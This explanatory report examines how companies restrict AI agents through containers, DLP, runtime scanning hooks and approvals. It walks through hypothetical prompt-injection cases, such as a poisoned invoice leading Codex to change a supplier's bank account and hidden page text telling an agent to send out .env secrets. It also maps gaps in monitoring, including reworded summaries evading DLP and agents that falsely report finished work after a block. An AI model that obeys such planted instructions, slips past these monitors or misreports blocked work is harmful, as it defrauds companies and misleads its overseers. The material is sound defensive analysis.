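GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, has a similar file. According to GitHub's *Agent management for enterprises*, the file can control which plugins people install and whether they can use "allow all" commands, which let an agent run commands without asking. An employer can host the file on GitHub or install it on each computer. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* reports that in November 2026 GitHub added an option that makes employees install Copilot's skills, hooks, MCP servers and other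 additions through plugins. An administrator who controls the permitted plugins would then have one list to review instead of five or six.

These settings are stronger than an instruction in the agent's prompt. If the model requests a forbidden command, ordinary code blocks it, even if instructions in a malicious invoice led the model to make the request. But this code checks only the steps that pass through it. If Claude Code starts a permitted program, that program opens files itself, and a rule about Claude Code's file-reading tool may not apply.

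Administrators can restrict which approval and sandbox modes employees may choose in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A sandbox is a restricted environment for running commands. Codex itself applies these restrictions, but the operating system enforces the sandbox, including on programs that Codex starts.

A company can also put the enforcement outside the computer. *Microsoft Intune*, a guide from the makers of the AI gateway agentgateway, describes how Intune can install Codex and Claude Desktop and configure them to send their requests through the gateway. If someone changes the configuration, Intune repairs it. The gateway controls who may use which service and how much. It can block model and tool requests that pass through it, but not a command that deletes a local file.

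Chrome and Edge also let administrators choose which extensions people may install and block those extensions from accessing particular websites. A company could allow a browser agent but prevent it from reading or clicking anything on the payroll site. The browser enforces this rule, so the rule applies even if the extension isn't designed to follow it.

Administrators need separate policies for an agent built into the browser, because it isn't an extension. A Google policy turns off Gemini in Chrome, and a Microsoft policy controls whether Copilot in Edge can read page contents. In both cases the same company makes the agent and the software that restricts it.

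| Setting | What enforces it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Windows AI policies for agent connectors | Windows | Connectors that go through Windows |
| Apple privacy profiles | macOS | Protected folders and control of other apps |
| Managed settings for Claude Code and Copilot | The agent's program | Steps that the program checks |
| Permitted sandbox modes for Codex | Codex, then the operating system | Commands that run in the sandbox |
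| Chrome and Edge extension rules | The browser | Extensions in that browser |
| Gateway configuration | The gateway | Requests that pass through it |

Having to configure agents in several separate places is itself a problem for administrators. GitHub says that it doesn't manage agents running in VS Code, because VS Code has its own configuration for them. Turning off Copilot's cloud agent on GitHub also doesn't turn off Claude or Codex there. An administrator may therefore turn off one product in one place and believe that the company has turned off all agents.

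### How an execution container works

An execution container makes the operating system, rather than the agent, enforce limits on what the agent may do. *Microsoft Execution Containers* (October 2026) gives the reason: "An agent cannot be its own security authority." Microsoft's version, MXC, is a Windows 11 feature that developers can build into their agents. It can confine a single tool, model-written code, or the entire agent.

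The agent's developer decides what to run in a container and which files and network connections it needs. The administrator uses Intune to set the maximum access that any container for that agent may have. Windows compares the developer's requirements with the administrator's limit whenever the agent requests a container.

Windows creates the container if everything in the request falls within the ceiling. Otherwise, it denies the request and returns enough information for the agent to make a smaller one. The ceiling doesn't grant access by itself. If the administrator permits writing to ten folders and the agent requests one, the container can write only to that one.

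Windows then enforces the boundary on whatever runs inside the container. If the container can't open a folder, the agent can't either, even if the model misunderstood its task, followed a hidden instruction or wrote a faulty program.

For each folder, an administrator can deny access, allow only reading, or allow reading and writing. Administrators set network access separately. In June, Microsoft noted that MXC couldn't yet deny particular paths on Windows or filter connections by host. The Intune policy now includes denied folders. The guide describes the network options only as local and external connections, so a company that wants to allow one outside address should check whether it can do so without allowing all the others.

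Deciding the most an agent may access is harder than entering the settings. A coding agent may need a compiler in one folder, a shared library in another and temporary storage in a third, and it will fail if the policy omits any of them. Burgerhout recommends starting with MXC's learning mode because it lets administrators watch what an agent does before they enforce any limits. But the record lists what the agent used, which isn't necessarily what it should be allowed to use. If the agent opened the credentials folder during the trial, the administrator has to notice and leave that folder out of the policy.

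Containers also differ in how strongly they isolate an agent. InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* (2026) describes a range from isolating a process to isolating a whole Windows session, with miniature virtual machines planned. A virtual machine generally isolates more strongly because it runs its own copy of the operating system's core. Intune's policy initially covers only process containers.

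MXC became generally available in October, but the policy that lets administrators control it is newer. On 17 November, Microsoft said Intune was "rolling out" the policy for supported agents. Burgerhout listed the controls as a preview, and on 20 November Nair called them a private preview. Private previews are normally open only to selected customers, so many companies probably can't use the controls yet.

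The policy's reach is also narrow. It began with two agents, GitHub Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, and none of the four on the analyst's laptop is among them. The script could join them only if the analyst rewrote it to request containers, because Windows compares an agent's request with the ceiling and has nothing to compare if the agent makes no request.

Developers on Windows can also run software in Linux containers, which became generally available in September. Each container starts from an image, which is a package of software. *WSL containers are generally available on Windows* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Intune can disable these containers or limit them to images from approved sources. Administrators can therefore control which software goes into a container, but this doesn't tell them what an agent inside will do with it.

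### A payment program in a container

Suppose the program that turns approved invoices into a company's Friday payments has a rounding error, and the developer who maintains it asks Codex CLI to fix the error. Under the maximum permissions the administrator has set, Codex can read and write files in the project folder, but it can't access the folder of passwords and access keys or make external network connections.

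Codex first requests a container with the project folder and an external connection, so it can download a code library. Windows denies the request because the ceiling excludes external connections. Codex then requests a container with only the project folder, and Windows creates it.

| What the code in the container tries to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Edit the rounding calculation in the project folder | Windows allows it |
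| Open a password in the credentials folder | Windows refuses |
| Send the project to an outside server | Windows refuses |
| Delete a test that checks the payment totals | Windows allows it |
| Change which bank account the program pays | Windows allows it |

If a hidden instruction told Codex to collect passwords and send them to an attacker, the two restrictions would stop the code in the container from reading the passwords or reaching the attacker's server. This protection would work at any hour, whether or not the developer noticed the instruction.

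Even under a "no external network" rule, project files can leave the laptop, because some part of Codex normally has to connect to its model on OpenAI's servers. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a setup where the agent runs in the user's session while its tools and code can run in containers. When a tool reads a file and returns the contents, the part of the agent outside the container can send them to the model. A company that doesn't want OpenAI to receive its payment program needs a different model or rule.

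The bank account is the more serious problem. Suppose one of the sample invoices for testing in the project folder came from an attacker, who hid a message in it telling the agent that the supplier's account number has changed and that the program should always use the new one. Codex fixes the rounding error and also changes the account number. Windows allows both edits because Codex has permission to change files in that folder.

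The developer checks that the totals are now right and accepts the work. On Friday, a finance server runs the program outside the container, with the server's own passwords and bank connection, and the company pays £40,000 to the attacker. Codex never opened the credentials folder or contacted the bank, but it had changed a program that would later do both.

The administrator could restrict Codex further by moving the account numbers to a separate folder that it can only read. That would stop this edit, but the agent could still change the code that looks up the numbers. Making all the payment code read-only would prevent that too, but it would also stop Codex from fixing the rounding error. If the company wants an agent to change this program, it needs another person to read the changes before the finance server runs them.

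## Can data loss prevention catch an agent leaking data?

Data loss prevention (DLP) can catch an agent that sends out a recognisable copy of sensitive data, if the company's rules cover that agent and the route it uses. It is much less likely to catch a summary, because an agent can reword a secret and most DLP methods look for the original wording.

Suppose the accounts department keeps a Word document called Supplier Terms. It lists what 30 suppliers charge, their bank account numbers, and the largest price rise the company would accept from each. Its author labelled it Confidential. One supplier, Harlow Paper, emails to ask about next year's contract, and an analyst tells an agent to read the document and reply. Nobody has attacked the agent, but its reply mistakenly tells Harlow that the company could accept a rise of 6% and that a competitor charges £3.10 a ream.

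### How DLP recognises data

The simplest method is to search for patterns. An international bank account number, for example, begins with two letters for the country and two check digits calculated from the rest. A random string in the same format passes this check about one time in 97, so the software can ignore most lookalikes. It can also require a word such as "account" nearby. Pattern searches work well for bank details but can't find a negotiating limit such as the 6%, which has no distinctive format.

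Exact matching looks for the company's own data. The company gives the software scrambled versions, called hashes, of the values in a database, such as its suppliers' account numbers. The software hashes the strings in a document the same way and compares the results. This causes few false alarms, but somebody has to keep the list of hashes up to date.

A document fingerprint is a compact record of the wording of a form or document. The software compares new files with this record, so it can recognise a filled-in copy of a standard contract. A trained classifier is a machine-learning model that has learned from examples to recognise a type of document, such as a contract. It can recognise documents that were not among those examples, though it will sometimes be wrong.

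Data loss prevention software can check a file's sensitivity label instead of analysing its text, but this only works if somebody labelled the file correctly and the label stays with the data.

The table shows what each method would probably find if the agent attached Supplier Terms to its email, and what it would find in the agent's own summary. The entries follow from how the methods work, not from a test.

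| Method | Supplier Terms as an attachment | The agent's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | The bank account numbers | Nothing |
| Exact match | The account numbers, if they are on the company's list | Nothing |
| Fingerprint | The document, if the company has fingerprinted it | Probably nothing |
| Trained classifier | Probably a match, if it learned from similar documents | Possibly a match, but a few sentences give it little to work with |
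| Sensitivity label | "Confidential" | Nothing, unless the new email also has a label |

### One document, from reading to sending

DLP can run on the device, in the browser, on the network or in a cloud service such as email. Microsoft's *Close the gaps* (2026) explains how Purview, the company's family of data protection products, divides the work among the first three. Software on the device covers USB drives, the clipboard, printing and restricted apps, and has the widest choice of methods for recognizing sensitive data. The browser check runs in Edge for Business and inspects content before someone uploads it or submits a form. The network check covers traffic from desktop apps and add-ins that never passes through a browser.

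If the agent is Claude Code on the analyst's laptop, it first opens the document. The device software could block this if the administrator had listed the agent as a restricted app. But that rule applies before anyone knows what the agent will do with the document, so it would also block a harmless job such as checking the totals.

Next, the agent sends the text to its model, which may run on Anthropic's servers. The browser check doesn't apply because Claude Code doesn't run in a browser. Microsoft says device software isn't well suited to inspecting an encrypted request from an outside add-in, and the same is probably true of a request from a local agent. The network check could find the account numbers if the company routes the traffic through a service that decrypts it. But a company that has approved Claude Code for this work has already agreed to send documents to the model. Blocking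 the request would stop the agent from doing its job, and a company that allows it still won't know what will happen to the summary.

The model then returns the summary. Purview's network check can also classify what AI services return, but this summary contains no account numbers or label.

Finally, the agent emails Harlow Paper, and the email service checks the message. The service would probably have stopped the original document, because the label and account numbers are easy to find, but the summary contains almost nothing for it to match. A rule that the agent may email only approved suppliers wouldn't help either, since Harlow Paper is one of them.

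According to Microsoft's documentation, content that an agent creates in Agent 365 doesn't inherit the labels of its source documents, so it isn't automatically labeled or encrypted. Separate Microsoft guidance, *Manage Sensitivity Labels for Agent Embedded File Content*, warns that without the right configuration agents become "a label-stripping mechanism". An administrator who relies on labels therefore needs to find out how each kind of agent handles them.

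A system could catch the summary without recognising its wording by tracking what the agent has read. Tallam proposes rules that take account of the whole session, so an agent that had opened a confidential document could not send anything outside the company until the session ended. Such a rule would have stopped the email to Harlow Paper, but it would also have stopped harmless messages, so the company would need a person to release those.

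Another option is to keep the document away from the model. In Google Workspace, a DLP rule can prevent people from downloading, printing or copying a sensitive file in Google Drive, and Gemini, Google's assistant, then leaves that file out of its answers to them. Microsoft has a similar rule for its assistant, Copilot. Each rule covers only that vendor's assistant and files in its service, so neither would stop Claude Code from reading a copy on the laptop.

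Companies can also buy the network check from Microsoft's competitors. Purview works with Netskope's and iboss's network services, and Netskope also sells its own DLP. Another supplier's software may cover more apps or recognise more kinds of data, but it has the same difficulty with the summary.

Even the original document can get through if a rule doesn't support the way it is sent. Bertram (2026) explains in *Fix Purview DLP Paste to Browser Blocks on AI Sites* that Purview's check on pasting into a browser responds only to pattern-type conditions. A rule written with exact matching or a trained classifier would never apply to a paste. Bertram warns that such a rule looks the same in the policy list as one that works, and advises administrators to watch the system block a test paste before they rely on it.

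### Which agents the rules cover

A company can have good rules that don't apply to its agents. Microsoft's *Map Purview capabilities to agent types* shows large differences between products:

| Type of agent | Purview DLP |
|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot agents and agents registered in Entra | Yes |
| Agents from Copilot Studio and Microsoft Foundry, and the Channel Agent in Teams | Yes, though some other protections are missing |
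| Security Copilot, Copilot in Fabric and Facilitator agents | No; Purview only classifies their data |
| ChatGPT Enterprise agents | No; Purview classifies data and assesses insider risk |
| Claude Enterprise agents | No; Purview offers auditing but no information protection |

Three of the products without DLP are Microsoft's own. Microsoft tells administrators to treat this as a limit of the product, rely on detection instead, and accept the remaining risk. For Claude Enterprise, it recommends network controls or Defender for Cloud Apps, another Microsoft security product.

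Even where Purview supports DLP, an administrator may have to add each agent to the rules. Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific data protection controls* says that policies naming only users and groups "silently exclude agent instances". Microsoft's *Understand how agents change your data security posture* explains that a new employee joins a group and comes under its policies, but nothing equivalent happens when someone creates an agent.

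Companies may have to trade off limiting an agent's access against keeping its email under existing data loss prevention rules. The rules for an analyst's email should apply to messages the agent sends from the analyst's account, but if the company gives the agent its own, more limited account, they may not apply until somebody adds that account.

An administrator can't spot the mistake in the DLP reports, because they leave out agents that the policy doesn't cover. If the reports show no incidents for the invoice agent, it may have behaved well, or it may not be covered by any policy. Microsoft advises checking whether a busy agent produces any events. If it doesn't, no DLP policy covers it.

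Agents also handle being blocked worse than employees do. An employee who sees a warning can remove the bank details and resend the email, or phone a colleague, but an Agent 365 agent is "unaware of the block action", according to Microsoft's documentation. If DLP blocked the email to Harlow Paper, the agent might tell the analyst that it had replied and mark the enquiry as closed. Microsoft therefore recommends that the agent's owner receive the DLP alerts and work out which later steps the block has affected.

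Microsoft is extending DLP to more agents. It told customers in May that DLP would begin checking prompts in apps and agents built with Foundry from mid-year (Microsoft, 2026). It also applies device DLP to agents on company cloud PCs, which are Windows computers in Microsoft's data centres. For agents on employees' own laptops, it announced new data protection in November. Hoitingh (2026), a specialist who reviewed the announcements in *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026*, says most of the new features will enter public preview in January 2027. Until then, companies have to protect data from local agents mainly with device and network rules that Microsoft designed for people.

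### When Copilot ignored the rules

In early 2026, a fault in Microsoft 365 showed that a rule can fail even when the administrator has set it up correctly. The rule is meant to stop Copilot from using emails or files with a particular sensitivity label. Copilot may still list a labelled item as a source, but it isn't supposed to read or summarise the contents.

Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows the intended behaviour in a test run after Microsoft had repaired the author's system. The author sent a message about a fictitious "Project Bunny" with a Confidential label, then asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the contents.

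Before the repair, Copilot Chat summarised labelled emails in two Outlook folders, Sent Items and Drafts, even though companies had DLP rules against it. Microsoft attributed this to a "code issue" and tracked it as CW1226324. Other folders don't appear to have had the problem.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 January | Customers first report the fault, according to Office365ITPros |
| 3 February | Microsoft issues an advisory and starts to deploy a fix |
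| 10 February | Microsoft says the fix is still reaching customers |
| 18 February | Microsoft says it is contacting some affected users |
| 19 February | Microsoft is still monitoring the fix and expects to finish by its next update, due on 24 February |

It is unclear when the fault began. The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, which draws on Microsoft's messages to customers, reports that Microsoft found the cause and began the repair within three hours of logging the fault on 3 February. A week later, Microsoft changed its records to date the fault from 21 January. The Stack couldn't establish whether that was when an update broke the rule or when the first complaint came in. If it was when the first complaint came in, the fault could be older.

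Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* (2026) notes that Microsoft hadn't confirmed how many customers the fault affected, and TechInformed (2026) found that public copies of the incident notices gave no figure for the number of emails involved. A notice about the fault appeared on an IT support site for National Health Service staff in England. The NHS told BBC News that the emails' contents stayed with the people who had written them and that the fault hadn't exposed patient information, according to TahawulTech (2026).

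Microsoft replied that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". It said that its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact" but that Copilot hadn't behaved as intended. It later said it had deployed a configuration update worldwide for enterprise customers.

The first part of this reply is plausible, since the emails were drafts or sent messages in the user's own mailbox, and nobody has published evidence that Copilot showed them to anyone else. But the companies had written the DLP rule to keep those emails out of Copilot, not to hide them from the user, and the rule failed to do that for at least 13 days before Microsoft issued its advisory. If a company had promised a client that no AI system would process its documents, for example, Copilot would have broken that promise by processing them, even for a user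 who was allowed to read them.

The fault would also have been more serious in an agent that could send messages. Copilot Chat gave a summary to the person who asked for it. An agent could have emailed the same summary to a supplier, and the new message might have had no label for a second check to detect.

Companies were unlikely to find the fault by checking their settings, because the rule was switched on the whole time. They could have found it by testing, for example by having an administrator put an invented confidential message in each mail folder every week and ask Copilot about it. Office365ITPros points out that confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, so Microsoft could easily have tested that folder before release. To find out afterwards which emails Copilot had read, companies would have had to rely on its audit log, which has also had gaps.

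Copilot's DLP also has limits. Microsoft says the label rule doesn't cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025, and that policy changes can take up to four hours to reach Copilot. A separate rule can stop Copilot from answering when a prompt contains something like a card number, but it checks only the text the user types. If the analyst uploads Supplier Terms with the prompt, DLP doesn't scan the file. Hoitingh reported on 1 December that DLP still didn't scan uploaded or linked files, but that a preview of a fix was coming.

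Some of these gaps are closing. The label rule originally worked only for files in Microsoft's online storage, because Copilot looked up the label through the file's web address. itelio's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*, which reprints a Microsoft notice, explains that Office programs can now pass on the label themselves, so the rule can also cover files on a laptop. Microsoft plans another control for Cowork, the Copilot agent that carries out longer tasks. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) says the control will exclude unlabelled sensitive items if Purview has already classified them. Microsoft estimates it will arrive in January 2027.

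### How many alerts would be real?

Suppose a large company's DLP software checks 2 million events a day, such as emails, uploads and prompts, and 20 of them are real leaks. The software detects 95% of leaks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless events. These figures are invented but would describe a good product.

The software catches 19 of the 20 leaks. It also raises about 2,000 false alerts (0.1% of nearly 2 million). The security team therefore receives about 2,019 alerts a day, of which about one in 106 is real. If each alert takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes 168 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts.

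If L of N events are leaks, and the software has a detection rate of d and a false-alarm rate of f, the share of alerts that are real is d × L / (d × L + f × (N − L)). Because leaks are so rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Raising detection from 95% to 100% would add one real alert a day, while halving the false-alarm rate would remove about 1,000 false ones.

Agents could considerably increase the number of events, because they read files and send messages faster than people do. The table shows what happens if both events and leaks increase tenfold, and what happens if only events do.

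| Per day | Before agents | Ten times the events and leaks | Ten times the events, same leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events checked | 2 million | 20 million | 20 million |
| Real leaks | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| Leaks caught | 19 | 190 | 19 |
| Leaks missed | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| False alerts | About 2,000 | About 20,000 | About 20,000 |
| Real alerts as a share of all alerts | 1 in 106 | 1 in 106 | 1 in 1,054 |
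| People needed to check them | 21 | 210 | 209 |

If both numbers grow tenfold, each alert is as likely to be real as before, but the company needs 210 people to check the alerts and misses ten leaks a day. If the agents are careful and cause no extra leaks, the team has almost as much work but finds only 19 leaks. In either case, the company would need a false-alarm rate of 0.01% to get back to 2,000 false alerts.

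The actual workload might be lighter, because agents repeat themselves. If an invoice agent sets off the same false alarm 5,000 times, an analyst can dismiss the alerts as a group or write an exception. But the exception could also hide a real leak by the same agent.

Software can help sort the alerts. Microsoft's Data Security Triage Agent is generally available, and Microsoft (2025) says it creates a queue of the riskiest alerts with an explanation for each. Suppose a tool like this put 17 of the 19 real alerts in the top tenth of the queue. The team could then check about 200 alerts instead of 2,000. That would take two people, and the team would miss two more leaks a day. It would take testing to know whether any product sorts that well.

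The company could also let the software block suspicious events without waiting for a person. That would stop 19 leaks immediately, but it would interrupt about 2,000 harmless actions a day, or 20,000 with agents. Since some agents don't recognize that DLP has blocked them, many of those interruptions could leave jobs unfinished without anyone noticing.

No independent test seems to have measured how often DLP products catch leaks by agents, or how often they raise false alarms about agents. Buyers need both rates, because a vendor could truthfully advertise 95% detection for the system in the example even though more than 99% of its alerts are false.

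A company can roughly estimate what share of leaks its own DLP system catches by having agents send invented confidential documents, some copied and some summarised, to an outside mailbox it controls. It needs a fair number of test documents, because even if DLP catches all of 20 test leaks, the true detection rate could still plausibly be as low as 86%. To estimate the false alarm rate, it can check a random sample of alerts. Hoitingh expects Microsoft's forthcoming changes to its built-in patterns to alter what existing policies match, so a company should repeat the tests after such an update.

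### Harm without a leak

Even perfect DLP would prevent only some of the damage an agent can do. In the example of the £40,000 payment to the wrong account, no confidential data reaches an outsider. The payment instruction contains an amount and an account number, like any other. DLP can recognise an account number, but it cannot check whether the account belongs to the supplier. An exact-match list might even make matters worse, because a rule that looks for the company's real suppliers would ignore the attacker's account.

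Deleting a database is an even clearer case because it doesn't involve a transfer. The agent sends a short command and the records disappear. DLP might have flagged the agent if it had copied the customer table to an outside server.

The company needs to check the payment against the supplier's verified details or have a second person approve it. The database needs narrower permissions and a backup that the agent can't reach. To stop either harm as it happens, software has to inspect the agent's action before it takes effect, even if the action involves no sensitive data.

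## Can security software stop an agent in the middle of a harmful action?

Security software can stop some agents partway through a task, mostly when it detects instructions that someone has hidden in the material the agent is reading. It is much less likely to stop a harmful action that the agent chose on its own, because the scans check for signs of an attack, not for whether an action serves the user's purpose.

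### How a scan interrupts an agent

Some agent makers build in hooks, which are points in an agent's cycle where outside software can inspect a step and block it. Microsoft Defender's runtime protection uses three hooks to scan for prompt injection in the user's prompt, each tool request before the tool runs, and each tool's result. It then allows, records or blocks the step.

Microsoft gives the example of a coding agent that reads a project's documentation to answer a question. The page contains hidden text telling the agent to open the local .env file, where developers often keep passwords and access keys, and post its contents to an outside address. With Claude Code, the sequence would look like this:

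1. The developer asks the question. Claude Code passes it to Defender, which finds nothing wrong.
2. The model requests the documentation page. Defender scans the request and allows it.
3. The tool downloads the page, and Claude Code passes the text to Defender. Defender detects the hidden instructions and blocks the agent before any data leaves the laptop.

If Defender missed the hidden text, it would probably have two more chances to stop the attack, first when the model requested a tool to read the .env file and again when it requested one to send the contents. But those requests are harder to judge by themselves, since developers' tools often read .env files for legitimate purposes.

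The scan of a tool's result can keep the agent from acting on that result, but it can't undo what the tool has already done. This is fine when the tool only downloads a page, but if the tool deletes a folder, only the scan before the tool runs can prevent the loss.

When Defender blocks a step, the developer gets a Windows notification and a message in the agent's window explaining what was blocked and why. A person at the keyboard can then finish the job another way, but if the agent is working overnight, there may be nobody to read the message.

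### Which agents Defender can interrupt

For some agents without hooks, Defender can inspect the network traffic between the agent and its model. This works because an agent normally sends the model whatever it has just read, including any hidden instructions. Appel, in *Configure AI agent runtime protection preview with Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, lists the agents that each method supports:

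| Method | Supported agents |
|---|---|
| Hooks | Claude Code, Claude Desktop in Code mode, GitHub Copilot CLI, the GitHub Copilot app, and the VS Code extensions for Claude Code and GitHub Copilot |
| Network inspection | OpenClaw, Ollama Desktop, ChatGPT Classic, and ChatGPT Desktop in Chat mode |

Network inspection doesn't work with the newer web protocol HTTP/3 or with apps that use certificate pinning, which means they accept only a particular security certificate.

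On the analyst's laptop, Defender could therefore interrupt Claude Code and ChatGPT Desktop, but not Cline or the home-made script. Its coverage of ChatGPT Desktop is only partial. *Network Inspection*, documentation from the rival security company CrowdStrike, shows that the app also has a Work tab for Codex, and that tab isn't on Defender's list.

The list has grown since June. It then contained only Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, and Miller called the coverage "a narrow but important range of AI agents". All of the coverage is for Windows.

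On 17 November, Microsoft announced on its *defender news* page that runtime protection was generally available on Windows, but in late November Appel's guide still called it a public preview. The guide also said that devices needed test versions of Defender's updates, which aren't advisable for a whole company. An administrator should check which version the company's devices have.

Intune now has a ready-made policy for runtime protection, but that policy turns on only the hooks. Administrators have to turn on network inspection with a separate script, so a company that used only the policy would leave ChatGPT Desktop and OpenClaw unprotected.

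Agents in the cloud need different protection. Petri's *Microsoft Defender Adds Runtime Protection for AI Agents in Agent 365* reported in July that Defender could inspect the prompts and responses of agents built with Copilot Studio and Foundry. According to Trent, who writes a newsletter on Microsoft security, the Agent 365 protection covers tool calls only if they go through Microsoft's Work IQ MCP service or MCP tools the company has registered.

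### Would it catch a bad choice?

Security software probably cannot stop an agent in the middle of a harmful action if nobody has attacked the agent. Microsoft's documentation says that runtime protection helps detect "prompt injection and dangerous actions", but it describes detecting only injection, and the resulting alert is called "Suspicious AI prompt injection".

Hidden text on an invoice is the only one of the possible causes of the £40,000 payment that Defender could detect. If the clerk ordered the change, Defender receives an ordinary request from an authorised user. If the agent confused two suppliers, the prompt is harmless, the invoice is genuine, and the tool request writes a number in a spreadsheet cell.

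An attacker might also print a false account number on an invoice without including any instructions to the agent, so a scan for prompt injection would have nothing to detect. People were defrauding accounts departments this way long before agents existed.

The hook gives software a chance to stop all of these changes, because the agent has to pass on its request before it edits the cell. But the software has no rule to detect that the edit is wrong. Appel notes that hooks can run a company's own commands, so the accounts department could write a command that refuses any account number that differs from the one it has verified for that supplier. Somebody has to think of that rule in advance, though, and it has to catch the edit in whatever form the agent makes it.

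The scans also happen only at certain moments. Microsoft describes each one as a quick check "rather than continuous monitoring of the agent process". If Claude Code starts a program that runs for ten minutes, the hooks let Defender scan the request at the beginning and the output at the end, but not what the program does in between. Defender's ordinary endpoint protection still monitors the program while it runs, which is one reason pisinger regards runtime protection as an addition to antivirus software and least privilege rather than a replacement for them.

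### How CrowdStrike's product compares

CrowdStrike uses the same three hooks in Claude Code but can look for more than prompt injection. According to CrowdStrike's *Claude Code Collector*, a company writes its own rules for prompts, tool requests and tool results. In one example, a user asks Claude Code to search the web for a social security number, and CrowdStrike blocks the prompt before the model processes it. CrowdStrike can also alter a tool request or result and let the step continue.

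| | Microsoft Defender | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code hooks | Can block | Can block, or alter tool requests and results |
| What the scans look for | Mainly prompt injection | Prompt injection, sensitive data and forbidden topics, depending on the company's rules |
| Network inspection | Can block; supports four apps | Only reports; supports many more, including Codex CLI, Kiro and several AI websites in any browser |

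CrowdStrike's broader network coverage skips file attachments and any event larger than one mebibyte (about a million bytes), so it wouldn't scan a poisoned invoice that the clerk attached to a ChatGPT message. CrowdStrike's hooks in Claude Code don't cover the model's replies, its reasoning, or the context of any further agents it starts.

CrowdStrike's hook sends each step to the company's servers for a decision, and the documentation describes errors caused by a wrong access token or a server fault. Before relying on any such product, an administrator should test whether the agent continues when a scan fails.

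In September, CrowdStrike (2026) announced Falcon Guardian, which it says connects a supported agent's prompts and tool calls with what happens next on the device. This could help security staff spot mistakes that no attacker caused, such as an agent deleting 4,000 files when asked to tidy a folder. CrowdStrike also says the product can automatically block malicious agent behaviour, but such a mistake may look like normal work until someone compares it with the instruction.

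### Errors and delays

CrowdStrike advertises that it detects 99% of prompt attacks and takes 100 milliseconds or less. Microsoft describes Defender's added delay only as "minimal". Neither of these vendor descriptions includes a false-alarm rate.

The delay from scanning is unlikely to matter much. If an agent makes 200 tool calls during a job, the software scans one prompt, 200 requests and 200 results, or 401 items in all. At 100 milliseconds each, the scans add about 40 seconds.

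False alarms could be a bigger problem. Suppose the software wrongly flags one harmless item in 1,000, and its errors are independent. The chance that a harmless job passes all 401 scans is 0.999^401, or about 67%, so the software would interrupt about a third of harmless jobs. Reducing that to about 4% would require a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000.

A 99% detection rate also protects less than it seems to against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who finds wording that works can use it again. This supports David C's advice to limit the agent's tools on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

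### Recording or blocking

Defender can run in audit mode, which records a detection but lets the agent continue, or in block mode, which stops the agent. Microsoft recommends starting in audit mode on a few devices, reviewing the alerts for one to two weeks, extending audit mode to more devices, and blocking only once the alerts prove accurate.

Audit mode doesn't block attacks. Defender marks every audit alert "Informational", whereas alerts in block mode range from low to critical. During the trial, an attacker could steal a developer's passwords and leave only an alert that analysts normally read last. Someone should therefore check each audit alert as a possible successful attack. *Get Started with AIDR for Agents* describes a separate log status, "Alerted", for steps that CrowdStrike's software would have blocked if it had been enforcing its rules, which makes this check a little easier.

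A two-week trial gives a good idea of the false-alarm rate, because busy agents produce thousands of harmless steps. The company learns little about missed attacks, since it may not face any in that time. Microsoft supplies a test prompt that tells the agent to abandon its safety rules. Appel's guide shows Defender blocking it in Claude Code, but one reader commented there that the same test produced no alert even though everything appeared to be on. The prompt contains a fixed code, so passing the test probably shows that the hook works, but not how well Defender recognises an unfamiliar attack.

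The case for moving to block mode quickly is strong for a coding agent with access to passwords. A false alarm delays the developer by a few minutes, while replacing stolen passwords could take days. A company should test for longer if an interruption could itself do damage, for example by stopping the agent after it has paid only half of the suppliers.

### Asking a person

Many agents can ask the user for approval before they run a tool. This can catch mistakes that a scan would miss, because the clerk knows what the job is for. If the agent asks to change Harlow Paper's account number, the clerk may remember that Harlow never mentioned a new bank. But to judge a request to run a program called update.py, the clerk would have to read the program and understand it.

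Approval works badly when the agent asks for it before every action. Reading 200 requests at ten seconds each would take 33 minutes, and many people would probably start approving them unread well before the end. If the agent asks only about actions that are costly or hard to undo, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend, people are more likely to read each request. The request should also state exactly what the agent will change. For large payments, someone other than the clerk should approve, since the clerk may be committing fraud.

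### Risk scores and agents that check agents

Security software can also restrict an agent whose behaviour looks increasingly dangerous. *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* (Bishop, 2026) reported on 19 October that Microsoft would assess each agent's risk and could then block it from making changes, require human intervention or shut it down. On 17 November, Microsoft moved its continuously updated view of agent risk into preview.

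Microsoft says its new controls can restrict a risky agent without affecting the employee's own access. That is an improvement on cutting off a whole laptop because it has ChatGPT Desktop installed. But the software has to distinguish the agent from the employee, which is easier when the agent has its own identity.

A risk score rises only after the software has detected some evidence of risk. If an agent changed 30 suppliers' account numbers, its score might rise after the first few changes, early enough to prevent the rest. But a single wrong account number is enough to misdirect £40,000, and the score might not rise in time to prevent that.

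An attacker can also reach an agent through its user's account, without hiding instructions in a document. In an attack that Microsoft described in November, someone tricks a developer into authorising a sign-in to GitHub, then misuses GitHub Copilot CLI through the developer's account. Defender can respond by disabling the GitHub account and ending its sessions.

Microsoft has also proposed using agents to supervise other agents. In October, it introduced Guardian Agents, which check another agent before each action, in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026). *Microsoft: KI-Agenten sind Insider* (Cornelißen, 2026) pointed out that the announcement gave no release date, preview status or licence for Guardian Agents. The same was true of dynamic permissions, which would give an agent access for a single task and remove it afterwards.

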